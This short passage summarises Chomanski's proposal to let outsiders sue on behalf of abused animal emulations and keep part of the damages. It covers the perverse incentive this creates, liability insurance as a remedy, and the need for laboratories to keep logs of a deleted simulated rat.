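Chomanski suggests allowing outsiders to sue on an animal emulation's behalf and keep some of the damages. This would give people a reason to look for abuse, but also a financial interest in the abuse happening. He thinks companies selling liability insurance to the emulation's makers might reduce that problem. A court would need to know what had happened to a simulated rat, so the laboratory would have to keep the logs even after deleting the rat.
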